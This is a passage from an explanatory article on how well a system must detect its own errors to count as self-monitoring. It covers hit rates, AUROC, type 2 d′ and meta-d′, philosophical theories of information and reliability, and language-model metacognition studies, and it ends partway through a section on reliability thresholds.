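# How sensitive to its own errors must a system be to count as monitoring itself?

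## What counts as an error signal, and how its sensitivity is measured

A system monitors itself when it registers how its own processing is going, including whether it has just made a mistake. Psychologists study self-monitoring in people and animals as part of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Researchers have recently looked for it in large language models too, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People disagree about how sensitive to its errors a system must be, including whether it is enough to retract wrong answers only slightly more often than right ones.

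A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps (its reasoning trace) before it answers. Suppose one writes partway through a problem that 17 × 6 is 112, then two lines later writes "wait, that is wrong" and changes the figure to 102. This is self-monitoring only if the model wrote those words because it had registered that something was wrong with the step. A model could also write "wait" every few hundred words out of habit, or whenever a problem looks hard, and the word would then sometimes follow a real mistake by luck. To begin to tell these possibilities apart, we need a record of many steps, both right and wrong, that shows where each "wait" fell.

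Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Metacognition in LLMs* that researchers often use "metacognition" to mean simply reflecting on an output and then revising it, which fits the psychological concept only loosely. Psychologists distinguish monitoring, in which a system assesses itself, from control, in which it acts on that assessment. Revision is a form of control, so it is at best indirect evidence of monitoring, even when researchers call it metacognition.

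There are four competing requirements for such a record. The most permissive is only that the signal be above chance, falling on errors more often than on right responses by more than sampling error would explain. A stricter requirement is that it be reliable, catching a good share of the errors and usually being right when it occurs. Others hold that it must be domain-general, so that the same sensitivity appears in arithmetic and in recalling faces without separate learning for each. The fourth requirement is that the signal depend on the error itself, so that if the step had been right and all else the same, the "wait" would have been absent or less likely.

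### Two levels of scoring

All four views can use the same experimental set-up. At the first level, the system does a task, and each response is marked right or wrong against an outside standard. At the second level, the researcher picks an error signal, which can be any internal or external event taken as a sign that the system has registered an error, such as a revision, a low confidence rating or an internal activation. The researcher then measures how well the signal matches the marks. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, use the established names "type 1" for the first level and "type 2" for the second. A system can do badly at the first level and well at the second, just as a weak student may know exactly which of her answers are wrong.

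Mistakes in marking a system's answers distort the measure of how well its confidence tracks their correctness. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, found that an automatic marker had rejected 53% of one language model's correct answers and 26% of another's, largely because it failed to recognize the right name inside a longer sentence. After he corrected the marks, the model whose confidence had looked the most informative of the four models tested dropped to third.

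Suppose now that a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and that its error signal falls as follows.

| | Signal | No signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Right answers | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| All answers | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is the share of wrong responses on which the signal occurs, here 30 of 200, or 15%. The false-alarm rate is the share of right responses on which it occurs, here 80 of 800, or 10%. Precision is the share of signals that fall on wrong responses, here 30 of 110, or 27%.

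Precision rises with the share of answers that are wrong. Signals placed at random would have a precision of 20%, because 20% of these answers are wrong. If half the answers were wrong and both rates stayed the same, precision would rise to 60%, even though the system would be no better at telling its errors from its correct answers.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids that dependence. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a stronger signal than a randomly chosen correct response, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a signal that is simply present or absent, one can work it out by hand. Draw one wrong and one right answer. The chance that only the wrong one carries the signal is 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.135. The chance of a tie, with both or neither carrying it, is 0.015 + 0.765 = 0.78, and half of that is 0.39. The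 sum is 0.525, and the general formula is

AUROC = (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate) / 2.

A graded signal, such as confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, gives a separate pair of rates for every cut-off, and the curve runs through all the pairs. *Translational biomarker discovery in clinical metabolomics*, a tutorial on medical tests, computes the area under the curve with the trapezoidal rule, which reduces to the formula above when there is only one cut-off. Its rough guide for biomarkers labels an area from 0.5 to 0.6 a "fail". But a single strict cut-off can hide part of a graded signal. If the "wait" appears only when some inner quantity passes a high threshold, and that quantity follows one bell curve for right answers and another of equal width for wrong answers, the AUROC of the quantity itself would be about 0.57.

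### Significance and size

The difference between 15% and 10% is borderline statistically significant. The usual test, which pools all the answers to estimate the sampling error, gives a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points and a z of about 2.0, just above the conventional threshold of 1.96. Estimating the error separately for right and wrong answers gives a z of 1.8, just below the threshold.

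With ten times the data and the same two rates, the pooled z would be about 6.4, and nobody would attribute the difference to chance. But the signal would be no better. It would still miss 85% of the errors, its AUROC would still be 0.525, and nearly three in four of its alarms would still be false. Significance measures how sure we can be that the signal has some sensitivity, and it grows with sample size.

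Servajean and Servajean (2026) faced this problem in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, where they ran at least 10,000 trials for each estimate. They decided in advance what range of differences was too small to matter, which for AUROC was 0.05 either way, and called a difference negligible when its whole 95% interval lay inside that range. If the same rule is applied to the distance from chance, the result from 1,000 answers is inconclusive and the result from 10,000 is negligible. With more data, the same signal becomes highly statistically significant even though, by this standard, it is too small to matter. The range is a choice, and disputes about how reliable an error signal must be are largely about where to set it.

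How often the signal is correct is a worse guide than any of these figures. In the example, the signal is correct about 750 answers (30 wrong ones flagged, 720 right ones left alone), but a system that never flagged anything would be correct about 800. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, show the same effect in a commercial model. They asked Gemini 3 Flash factual questions and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answers. Its claims about what it knew matched its actual performance 90.7% of the time, the highest rate among the three commercial models they tested. But it answered 93% of the questions correctly and claimed to know 96% of them, so most of the agreement came from saying yes to nearly everything. On a measure that removes this tendency, it ranked last of the three.

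### Sensitivity, readiness to doubt and calibration

The measure that Park and colleagues used is type 2 d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate after each has been converted to a position on the normal curve:

type 2 d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Zero is chance, and Park and colleagues treat values near 0.5 as low, 1.0 as moderate and 2.5 or more as close to the ceiling. The example comes to 0.25.

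Converting the rates to d′ is meant to separate sensitivity, which is how well the signal tells errors from right answers, from a general readiness to doubt. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example, though the paper had a different aim. Language models judged each of their own answers nine times, under different rules for flagging an answer as wrong. When one adverse verdict was enough, the hit rate was 95% and the false-alarm rate 69%. When all nine verdicts had to be adverse, the rates fell to 35% and 5%. These rates give a d′ of about 1.1 under the lenient rule and 1.2 under the strict one, so the change was almost entirely in readiness to flag, even though the hit rates alone would suggest that the models were far better at noticing their mistakes under the lenient rule.

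Type 2 d′ assumes that the internal signal is normally distributed with equal variance for correct and incorrect responses. Fleming and Lau report that this assumption generally fails for type 2 judgments, so a shift in how readily a system reports high confidence can change the score. In this respect they prefer AUROC calculated from graded ratings, because it doesn't assume a particular distribution.

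Calibration is different from sensitivity. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Cacioli imagines a model that always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity to its errors, because its ratings are the same for right and wrong answers. His second model states 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its average confidence is higher than its accuracy of 80%, but its ratings distinguish every error from the correct answers, which is what matters for whether a system registers its mistakes.

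Much of the confidence literature defines hits and false alarms the other way round, so that a hit is high confidence in a correct answer and a false alarm is high confidence in a wrong one. On those definitions, the example has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 85%. AUROC and d′ are the same either way, but the hit and false-alarm rates differ. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) uses the confidence literature's definitions. Shown its own answers to trivia questions, the language model Gemma 3 27B accepted 98% of the right ones (hits) and 68% of the wrong ones (false alarms). In terms of detecting errors, that is a hit rate of 32% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models check steps in advanced mathematics, likewise counts a correct step judged correct as a true positive. One model there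 labelled nearly everything "Correct" and so had a high true-positive rate, although it was poor at finding errors in the work of stronger models.

### Allowing for skill at the first task

AUROC still tends to rise when the first task gets easier. Someone who guesses on every question cannot tell her right answers from her wrong ones, because the right ones are correct only by chance, while someone who sees the material clearly has much more evidence for judging her answers. A higher AUROC may therefore reflect better performance on the task without any improvement in monitoring.

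Meta-d′ corrects for this in tasks with two possible answers. The first step is to compute ordinary d′, which measures how well the system tells the two kinds of question apart. Signal detection theory then gives the confidence ratings expected if the system used all of that information to judge itself. Meta-d′ is the d′ that such an ideal judge would need to produce the actual ratings. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. A ratio of 1 means the ratings use all the information that was available for the answer, and Fleming and Lau interpret 0.7 as a 30% loss. If the 1,000 questions were evenly balanced two-way choices and the system favoured neither option, its d′ would be 1.68 and its meta-d′ about 0.56, for an M-ratio of about a third.

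Servajean and Servajean estimated M-ratios of about 0.65 to 0.90 for three language models on simple judgements about sentences, such as whether one came from speech or writing. In one comparison, AUROC and M-ratio ranked the models in opposite orders because the model with the higher AUROC had an easier task. They add that these results don't settle whether the models genuinely monitor themselves or only mimic people.

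Cacioli points out that open questions offer no two-way choice from which to compute d′, and that applying the method to them anyway gives an M-ratio near 1 for any system. Instead of the M-ratio, he measured the share of the uncertainty about correctness that the confidence signal removes. His four models scored between 15% and 30% on trivia questions. The signal in the 1,000-answer example removes about 0.4%, though it is a yes-or-no flag, which can carry less information than his graded ratings.

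### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

When the reasoning model replaced 112 with 102, it registered a mistake, identified the faulty step and supplied the right figure. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) defines these as separate tasks: detection is judging whether a solution contains an error, localization is naming the first wrong step, and correction is producing a solution with the right answer. Only detection bears directly on whether a system registers its errors, but corrections are easier to count.

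The difference matters because a system can detect errors without being able to correct them, or correct them without detecting them. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) found that language models of the time struggled to find mistakes in reasoning but corrected them well once told where they were. In Li's tests on grade-school word problems, Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions as wrong, but repaired 43 when asked to check and correct them. GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised 137 of 168 and repaired 45. A model may reach the right answer by solving the problem again, without noticing that its first answer was wrong. These are small, old models, and Li gives no false-alarm rates, so GPT-3.5's 82% recognition rate may only reflect a tendency to call solutions wrong, whether or not they are.

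It is just as common for a system to detect errors without correcting them. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma changed its answer in 97% of the cases where it had flagged a real error and in 27% of those where it had missed one. When it changed an answer, the new one was right roughly 28 to 40% of the time, whether or not it had flagged the error. In the study by Samanta and colleagues, a majority vote over the nine verdicts flagged 70% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, a d′ of about 1. But the correction procedure that followed fixed 6.3% of the initially wrong answers and made 12.7% of the initially right ones wrong. A researcher who looked only at the final score would have concluded that the models could not tell their right answers from their wrong ones at all.

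Counts of revisions in reasoning traces carry the same risk. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) sorts the rechecks that models write into corrective ones, which find an error and lead to a correction, and confirmatory ones, which find none. About 85 to 95% were confirmatory, but this group includes both rechecks that correctly pass a sound step and rechecks that miss an error. Telling them apart requires knowing which steps were wrong.

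## The view that any above-chance discrimination is enough

On the most permissive view, a system monitors itself if its error signal flags wrong answers more often than right ones, by any margin. The reasoning is that a system can monitor itself badly and still be monitoring itself. The system in the earlier example, which flagged 15% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, would qualify as long as the difference is not due to chance.

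### A test made for animals

A monkey cannot say that it is unsure, so comparative psychologists needed a test of self-monitoring that doesn't rely on speech. Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, sets four criteria for a laboratory demonstration. Researchers must choose a primary behaviour that they can score for accuracy or efficiency. The subject's performance on it must vary, since otherwise nothing could correlate with it. Researchers must also choose a second observable behaviour, such as skipping a question, from which they can infer monitoring or regulation. Finally, they must check whether the two behaviours are correlated, for instance whether the subject skipped the questions it could not answer.

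Hampton sets no minimum size for the correlation. In the earliest animal study he discusses, a dolphin pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and another for any lower tone, and it made more mistakes as the lower tones approached 2,100 Hz. The experimenters then added a third paddle, which let the dolphin decline a trial and take an easy one instead. The dolphin rarely used this paddle for the lowest tones and used it more often as the tones neared 2,100 Hz. Hampton judges that the dolphin "clearly met the criteria". He adds that it may simply have learned which tones to avoid, but treats this as a further question about the mechanism behind its metacognition.

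It makes sense to leave out a minimum size because the correlation depends on the trials as well as on the animal. If the experimenters had played only tones just below 2,100 Hz, the dolphin would have found almost all of them hard, and its use of the third paddle would have been a much poorer guide to its mistakes. The same dolphin could therefore pass or fail a fixed minimum depending on the choice of tones. Even without a minimum, not every animal meets the criteria. Hampton reports that monkeys, dolphins and rats have done so, while pigeons have not reliably shown similar results.

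### Raising the probability of an error

Philosophers have arrived at a similar threshold by asking what it takes for one thing to carry information about another. Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that a signal R carries the information that S holds only if, given certain background conditions, P(S | R) = 1. For an error signal this would be

P(error | signal) = 1,

so that every "wait" would have to fall on a real mistake. Sebastián and Artiga, in *Information and Metacognition*, describe two problems with this requirement. In nature one state hardly ever makes another certain. And if representing something meant carrying information about it in Dretske's sense, nothing could ever misrepresent. A system that met his standard could never raise a false alarm, and probably no person or machine would count as monitoring itself.

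Later theories ask for much less. Stegmann, in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, compares several of them. In a 2007 paper the philosopher Nicholas Shea held that R carries information about a condition C if C is more likely when R occurs than when it does not, provided that this holds for a common natural reason and not by accident. Andrea Scarantino and Gualtiero Piccinini use the same inequality but allow accidental correlations. Applied to errors, it becomes

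P(error | signal) > P(error | no signal).

In the 1,000-answer example, 27% of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with 19% of the unflagged ones (170 of 890), so the signal carries information about errors. By Bayes' rule, flagged answers are more likely to be wrong than unflagged ones exactly when the system's true hit rate exceeds its true false-alarm rate. Apart from Shea's condition about accidents, then, any system that meets this condition carries information about its errors, and no other system does.

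Sebastián and Artiga argue that any threshold below certainty would seem arbitrary. Real representations vary so much that a fixed figure would probably exclude some of them and admit states that represent nothing. Nobody can say why a signal should have to make an error 60% likely rather than 55%. If certainty is too strict, the only other threshold that seems to need no defence is zero, so any rise in the probability of an error would be enough.

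Some theories avoid a fixed figure without accepting every rise in probability. Marius Usher compares probabilities with one another. In Sebastián and Artiga's version of his theory, a signal Rᵢ represents a state Sᵢ if, for every alternative j,

P(Rᵢ | Sᵢ) > P(Rᵢ | Sⱼ) and P(Sᵢ | Rᵢ) > P(Sᵢ | Rⱼ).

In words, the signal is more probable given Sᵢ than given any other state, and Sᵢ is at least as probable given this signal as given any other. Rosa Cao, in a comment published with their paper, objects that Usher offered the two conditions as separate accounts of two kinds of content, and that the combined theory is not his. The first condition alone is stricter than the permissive view. If a model writes "wait" after 15% of its errors but after 25% of its long multiplications, the word doesn't represent errors by this test, even though it follows errors at an above-chance rate.

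On Ruth Millikan's account, as Stegmann reports it, a correlation is strong enough if it has influenced how a creature uses the sign, through natural selection or learning. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, similarly requires a correlation to be strong enough to explain why the behaviour that relies on it persisted. He notes that an extremely weak correlation might be enough for avoiding predators, because being eaten is so harmful.

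The example can show how a threshold set by use would work. Suppose that rechecking an answer takes one unit of effort and always repairs an error, and that the harm from an uncaught error is measured in the same units. Rechecking the flagged answers is then worthwhile if an uncaught error does more than about 3.7 units of harm, which is 1 divided by 0.27. Rechecking the unflagged ones is worthwhile only above about 5.2 units. Between those two figures, even this weak signal is useful because it separates the answers worth rechecking from the rest. Below 3.7 units the system should recheck nothing, and above 5.2 it should recheck everything, so the signal makes no difference. A perfect signal would be useful whenever an uncaught error did more than one unit of harm.

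### Abilities that usually fail

A professional baseball batter who gets a hit in three of every ten attempts is very good at batting. The seven misses don't show that he lacks the ability, because hitting a professional's pitch is hard and most people would almost never do it. Perhaps we should judge error signals the same way.

Stegmann describes a sign that raises the probability of an event from 5% to 45%. The sign carries considerable information, but anyone who concluded from it that the event had occurred would be wrong 55% of the time. He distinguishes absolute support, which makes a conclusion likely, from incremental support, which makes it likelier than it was. An error signal with a precision of 45% would give a system only incremental support for concluding that it had made a mistake. That might justify rechecking an answer but not retracting it.

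High precision does not show that a signal carries information, because it may only reflect a high error rate. Shea's definition therefore compares how likely an event is with and without the sign.

Animals are sensitive to the same comparison. Stegmann describes experiments in which Robert Rescorla exposed rats to tones and electric shocks. When shocks came only with the tone, rats learned to expect a shock from it almost as strongly when the chance was 20% as when it was 40%. When the chance of a shock was 20% with or without the tone, they hardly learned the connection. The tone was followed by a shock 20% of the time in both cases, but it made a shock more likely only when shocks never came without it.

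Researchers sometimes credit language models with an ability based on similar success rates. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that models can sometimes notice a concept that experimenters inserted into the models' internal activations. *Introspection or entropy?* gives the rate as about 20% of trials for two Claude models under the best settings.

But these examples mostly support the claim that an ability can have a low success rate, and a low rate can still be well above the baseline. The batter does far better than a novice would, and Rescorla's tone raised the chance of a shock from zero. A signal that occurred on 20% of errors and 1% of right answers would miss most errors, but its d′ would be about 1.5, six times that of the 1,000-answer example. A signal with rates of 15% and 10% is more like a batter who gets a hit in 15% of his attempts where a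 novice would in 10%. We might well credit him with a little skill, but only if we were sure the difference was real.

### What a large sample can find

If the requirement were that discrimination be statistically above chance, whether a system met it would depend partly on the number of trials. A model that flags 10.5% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones would almost certainly fail a test on 1,000 answers and probably pass one on 200,000, even though the model itself hadn't changed. People would also be at a disadvantage, because nobody could answer 200,000 questions.

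With large samples, signals that have nothing to do with noticing mistakes would also meet this standard. Answers to hard questions tend to be longer, so they probably contain more commas, and they are more often wrong. Given enough answers, the number of commas would predict errors at a statistically significant level.

One reply is that significance concerns the researcher's evidence, while the requirement concerns the system's true rates. A model either is or isn't more likely to flag its wrong answers than its right ones, however many answers anyone has collected. This resolves the case of the model that fails a small test and passes a large one, but it doesn't exclude the commas, because their true relation to error is presumably above zero too. In a complicated system, few features are likely to be entirely unrelated to error, and if a feature is rarer on errors, its absence could serve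 as the signal. Nearly every system would then monitor itself in many ways at once.

Another reply is to require a difference large enough to matter, such as an AUROC at least 0.05 above chance, the margin used by Servajean and Servajean. A yes-or-no signal would then need a hit rate at least 10 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. This would probably exclude the commas, but it would also exclude the signal in the 1,000-answer example. It also brings back the kind of cut-off that seemed arbitrary before. Someone who adopts it accepts that monitoring must be reliable to some degree, and disagrees with the stricter view only about how reliable. A minimum based on use, like Millikan's or Shea's, is easier to justify, but it changes with how much harm errors do and how much effort rechecks take.

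### An error, or something that goes with errors

The commas would be a poor example of self-monitoring even if they were strongly related to error. Sebastián and Artiga argue more generally that correlation alone cannot distinguish a metarepresentation (a representation of another representation) from a representation that is about something in the world but is regularly caused by another representation.

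Sebastián and Artiga's main example is seeing a red object move. One brain state responds to red, another responds to motion, and a third combines the two. The combined state is about the object, but it correlates more closely with the two states that produce it, because less can go wrong between those states and the combined one than between the object and the combined one. A theory based only on correlation would therefore imply that people represent their own brain states whenever they see a red object move. Sebastián and Artiga first made the argument with the motion state alone. Dan Ryder pointed out in a comment that this version fails if many moving things are not red, because the motion state then often occurs without the combined one. He suggested using the two states together, and they accepted the correction.

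Sebastián and Artiga argue that the theory can also misclassify a metarepresentation as a representation of the world. Suppose a state represents someone's own seeing of red, but has a second cause that happens, in her surroundings, to accompany red things. The state will then sometimes occur when a red thing is present but she has failed to see it. It may therefore correlate better with red things than with her seeing them, in which case the theory would imply that it represents the world and not her own seeing. Cao replies that if an outside object really is the best predictor of a state, we need some independent reason to call the state a metarepresentation, and that Sebastián and Artiga only stipulate that it is one. But their paper does give a reason to doubt the theory's classification, which is that a creature's capacity to represent its own seeing shouldn't depend on an accident of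 its surroundings.

A reasoning model's "wait" raises the same problem. If the word appears more often after wrong steps than after right ones, it probably also appears more often after hard steps than after easy ones. The difficulty of a multiplication is a fact about the problem, but self-monitoring has to register a fact about the model's own processing, such as that it got the multiplication wrong. The hit and false-alarm rates are consistent with the model detecting either its errors or the difficulty of the problem. This is true whether the rates differ by five percentage points or 50, so requiring a larger difference does not answer the objection.

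A more promising answer also requires function or use. Sebastián and Artiga discuss the proposal that a metarepresentation is a state whose function is to indicate other representations, where a state's function is usually the effect for which selection favoured it. Shea develops a related idea. He calls his definition of correlational information "extremely liberal" and doesn't treat such information as enough for representation. The correlation must also help explain, without relying on a further correlation, how the system performs a task that evolution, learning or its own survival has stabilized. Cells in a frog's eye respond to small dark moving things, but this helps the frog only because such things are often flies. The correlation between the cells and nutritious flying objects explains the frog's success directly, so on Shea's account the cells represent those objects.

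This account may be more generous to reasoning models than it first appears. Suppose a model writes "wait" whenever a step looks hard, and training preserved the habit because the rechecks that followed caught mistakes. The correlation with error explains directly why the habit survived, while the correlation with difficulty explains it only because hard steps are often wrong. So the "wait" seems to represent an error, even though difficulty triggers it. If the habit survived because extra work helps on hard problems whether or not there has been a mistake, the "wait" would represent difficulty instead. To decide between these, we'd have to know what the training rewarded and why the habit helped, which we can't learn from a table of hits and false alarms.

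Sebastián and Artiga doubt that function can simply be added to correlation. It may again be unclear whether a state's function is to carry information about an inner state or an outer one, and an account of function precise enough to settle this might make correlation unnecessary. Cao would accept that result, since function is as respectable a scientific notion as correlation. But the permissive view has a problem whether function supplements correlation or replaces it. If function decides what a signal is about, a signal that discriminates errors better than chance may still not be a signal of error.

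### The dispute over lightweight introspection

Philosophers have a similar debate about introspection. François Kammerer and Keith Frankish define it as a process by which a system represents its current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control what it is doing. Their definition doesn't require consciousness or any particular level of accuracy. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) take a similar approach, which they call "lightweight", in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*

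Comsa and Shanahan asked a language model to work out its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. The model wrote a passage and then judged from it whether the setting was high or low. It could recognize a low setting, and also a high one when they prompted it to write more text first, though its accuracy varied. They count a correct answer as a minimal case of introspection, because the setting helped cause the report. They don't count a model's description of how it composed a piece of creative writing.

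Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, argues that the lightweight account is too permissive. The model judged its temperature from text that anyone could read, and it might have done just as well with another model's text. She compares the model to someone who reads a muddled paragraph about elephants and guesses that the writer was anxious, which they could do whether or not they wrote it. Kammerer and Frankish themselves exclude the case of a scientist who learns about her own mind by applying a theory to her behaviour. Zakharova suggests testing whether models judge their own output better than other models' output. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, go further and argue that behaviour alone can never establish strong claims about introspection.

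Zakharova's broader objection is that this kind of monitoring is very common. She describes a heating system whose thermostats measure each room, exchange readings, adjust the heat and send reports to the owner's phone. Defenders of the lightweight account can reply that a thermostat has no mental states to represent. She answers that the monitoring process could be the same in a system with mental states, so nothing in the account is distinctive of introspection.

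Her argument is about introspection, especially as evidence of consciousness, and she grants that the heating system monitors itself, so someone who holds the permissive view of self-monitoring could accept most of her argument. The thermostats are also an imperfect example of monitoring for errors, since they measure the rooms. A system that could detect that a room was still cooling after it had turned up the heat would come closer to detecting a fault in its own operation. Many ordinary machines can do this, and on the permissive view a reasoning model need not do anything more to monitor itself.

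## The view that the signal must be reliable

People who hold a stricter view of self-monitoring think a monitor must be something that the system, or the people who use it, can rely on. For them, a signal that misses most errors, or is usually a false alarm, doesn't count. A smoke alarm that sounded in 15% of fires and on 10% of ordinary evenings, for example, would be better than chance but too unreliable to be useful.

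In the 1,000-answer example, 89% of the answers carry no signal, and knowing that an answer carries none lowers its chance of being wrong only from 20% to 19%. Someone deciding which answers to trust would nearly always make the same decision without checking for the signal.

### Reliable processes and justified beliefs

The philosophical background to this view is process reliabilism, a theory of justified belief that Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. It holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Perception, memory and good reasoning meet this condition, while wishful thinking and guesswork do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains that Goldman left the required proportion of true beliefs vague, though it must be well above half.

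We can apply this to an error signal by treating each signal as a belief that the answer is wrong. In the example, only 27% of these beliefs are true, which is far too few to count as reliable. We could also treat the absence of a signal as a belief that the answer is right. About 81% of those beliefs are true, but 80% of all the answers were right, so the absence of a signal adds little information. A reliabilist about monitoring therefore has to consider how much information the signal adds, as well as how often it is correct.

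This argument has a gap, because Goldman's theory concerns which beliefs are justified, and wishful thinking still produces beliefs even though it is unreliable. Someone could accept the theory and still say that a system with a poor error signal monitors itself but isn't justified in believing what the signal indicates. The stricter view can rule this out only if "monitoring" is a success word, like "remembering". Someone who seems to recall a dinner that never took place hasn't remembered it. Ordinary usage is divided on whether "monitoring" works this way. A hospital could hardly claim to be monitoring a patient's heart with a device that missed 85% of cardiac arrests, but an engineer would still call the device a faulty heart monitor.

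A better argument appeals to the purpose of monitoring. Michaelian (2012), in *(Social) Metacognition and (Self-)Trust*, argues that self-monitoring is fundamental to the reliability of human memory. If monitoring exists to make something else reliable, we can judge it by how much it improves that reliability. If the system in the example withheld every answer that carried the signal, the accuracy of its remaining answers would rise from 80% to 81%.

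### Which process, and over which cases?

Only a kind of process can be reliable, because a single event happens only once. Conee and Feldman (1998) argue in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* that this leaves reliabilism radically incomplete, because every event belongs to many kinds. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and believes there is a maple tree nearby. Her belief comes from seeing, from judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and from identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, in this case the window glass. The last kind is generally unreliable, and the first two are much more reliable. Until someone identifies the relevant kind, reliabilism implies nothing about whether Smith's belief is justified. Choosing the kind case by case to match a verdict we have already reached would be like explaining every horse race by saying that "the suitable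 type" of horse won.

A "wait" after 17 × 6 = 112 raises the same problem. It is a revision, a recheck of some arithmetic and a recheck of a two-digit multiplication. Suppose that half of the 1,000 answers were to arithmetic questions and half to geometry questions, and that the signals fell like this:

| | Wrong answers with signal | Right answers with signal | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 25 of 100 | 10 of 400 | 71% |
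| Geometry | 5 of 100 | 70 of 400 | 7% |
| Both | 30 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 27% |

With the same totals as before, the "wait" is probably right if we class it with other signals in arithmetic, but probably a false alarm if we class it with all the system's signals. The permissive view has the same difficulty, because the signal is above chance overall but below chance in geometry.

One way to choose the relevant kind, proposed by James Beebe, is to take all the beliefs that come from the same information-processing procedure and divide them until no further division would make a statistical difference. This would separate arithmetic from geometry. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson reply that Beebe's method may fail to pick out a single kind, or may make reliability the same as truth. If the divisions continued until each class held only correct signals or only false alarms, any signal that happened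 to be right would count as reliable.

Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, relies on cognitive psychology instead. He defines an algorithm as a step-by-step procedure. A task may have several; for example, one can multiply by looking up the product in a large table, by repeated addition, or digit by digit as schools teach it. Parameters are general psychological variables that affect the processing, such as attention or arousal. For Lyons, two beliefs come from the same kind of process if they share both the algorithm and the values of the relevant parameters. He treats the choice of environment as a separate question, and notes that one algorithm can be reliable for some inputs and unreliable for others. If a single algorithm produced every "wait" in the table, the signal could be one process that works well on arithmetic and badly on geometry. If two algorithms produced the word, we should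 score them separately. Lyons's answer is principled, but to apply it to a reasoning model we would have to know which algorithm produces the word, and the table doesn't show which one does.

Goldman has replied that we often recognize a reliable process without being able to describe it. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots with roughly the same technique each time. He can conclude that she has a reliable way of shooting, even though he couldn't say how she grips the ball or chooses her angle. Similarly, researchers who score a model's revisions on a fixed set of problems can learn whether it revises reliably on those problems without being able to describe how it does so. But they can't tell from the scores how it would do on other kinds of problem, just as Henry can't tell how Geraldine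 would shoot from the other end of the court.

Conee and Feldman doubt that any solution will work. Frise, in *Metacognition As Evidence for Evidentialism*, makes a similar complaint about memory. He argues that process reliabilism makes no unique and accurate prediction in ordinary cases where someone recalls a fact and is intuitively justified in believing it. These are serious problems for a theory that must determine whether a particular belief is justified. They are less serious for a theory of monitoring, which can describe a system as monitoring its arithmetic reliably and its geometry unreliably without settling which description best fits a particular "wait". But "reliable" means little until someone states the range of cases.

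### Two kinds of reliability

"Reliable" is ambiguous in another way, which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith brought out in the 1990s. Nanay (2023), in *The selective advantage of representing correctly*, uses his distinction to ask whether evolution favours animals that represent the world correctly. A way of forming beliefs has high Cartesian reliability if its beliefs are usually true, and high Jamesian reliability if it usually produces a belief when there is a fact to be believed. For an error signal these become

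Cartesian reliability = P(error | signal), which is precision, and

Jamesian reliability = P(signal | error), which is the hit rate.

A signal that occurred on 20% of errors and never on a right answer would have perfect Cartesian reliability, because every signal would mark an error, but poor Jamesian reliability, because it would miss 80% of errors. A system that doubted every answer would have perfect Jamesian reliability, but its Cartesian reliability would equal its error rate.

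Nanay illustrates the trade-off with two mice. The first runs whenever anything approaches, even the shadow of a plane, so most of its alarms are false but it is unlikely to meet a cat. The second runs only from things that smell like a cat and have visible whiskers, so its alarms are more often correct, but it is unlikely to survive a cat without whiskers. The first mouse does better where such cats are common, and the second does better where food is scarce and running uses a lot of energy. Nanay concludes that neither kind of reliability is an advantage in every environment, although he makes an exception for representations that directly guide an action, such as an animal's representation of where an apple is when it reaches for it.

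The lenient and strict flagging rules that Samanta and colleagues compared show the same trade-off. If one in five answers had been wrong, moving from the lenient rule to the strict one would have raised precision from 26% to 64% but cut the hit rate from 95% to 35%. Unless the required kind of reliability is specified, either rule could pass while the other fails, even though the models discriminated about equally well under both.

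Which kind of reliability matters depends on how the signal is used. Precision is the natural measure for deciding whether to retract a particular answer. Catching most of the errors matters more for trusting the answers that carry no signal. If the system in the example had the detector that never raises false alarms, and withheld the 40 answers it flagged, 83% of the remaining answers would be right. With a detector that has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, 94% of the unflagged answers would be right, but half of the alarms would be false, so the system would also withhold 160 good answers.

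Precision also falls as the system improves at its task, because it depends on the error rate. With the original hit and false-alarm rates, a system that got 98% of its answers right would have a precision of 3%.

### A threshold set by what revision gains

Defenders of the permissive view argued that any threshold above zero would be arbitrary. A reliabilist can answer that a signal must be good enough to act on, and for revision we can calculate how good it must be.

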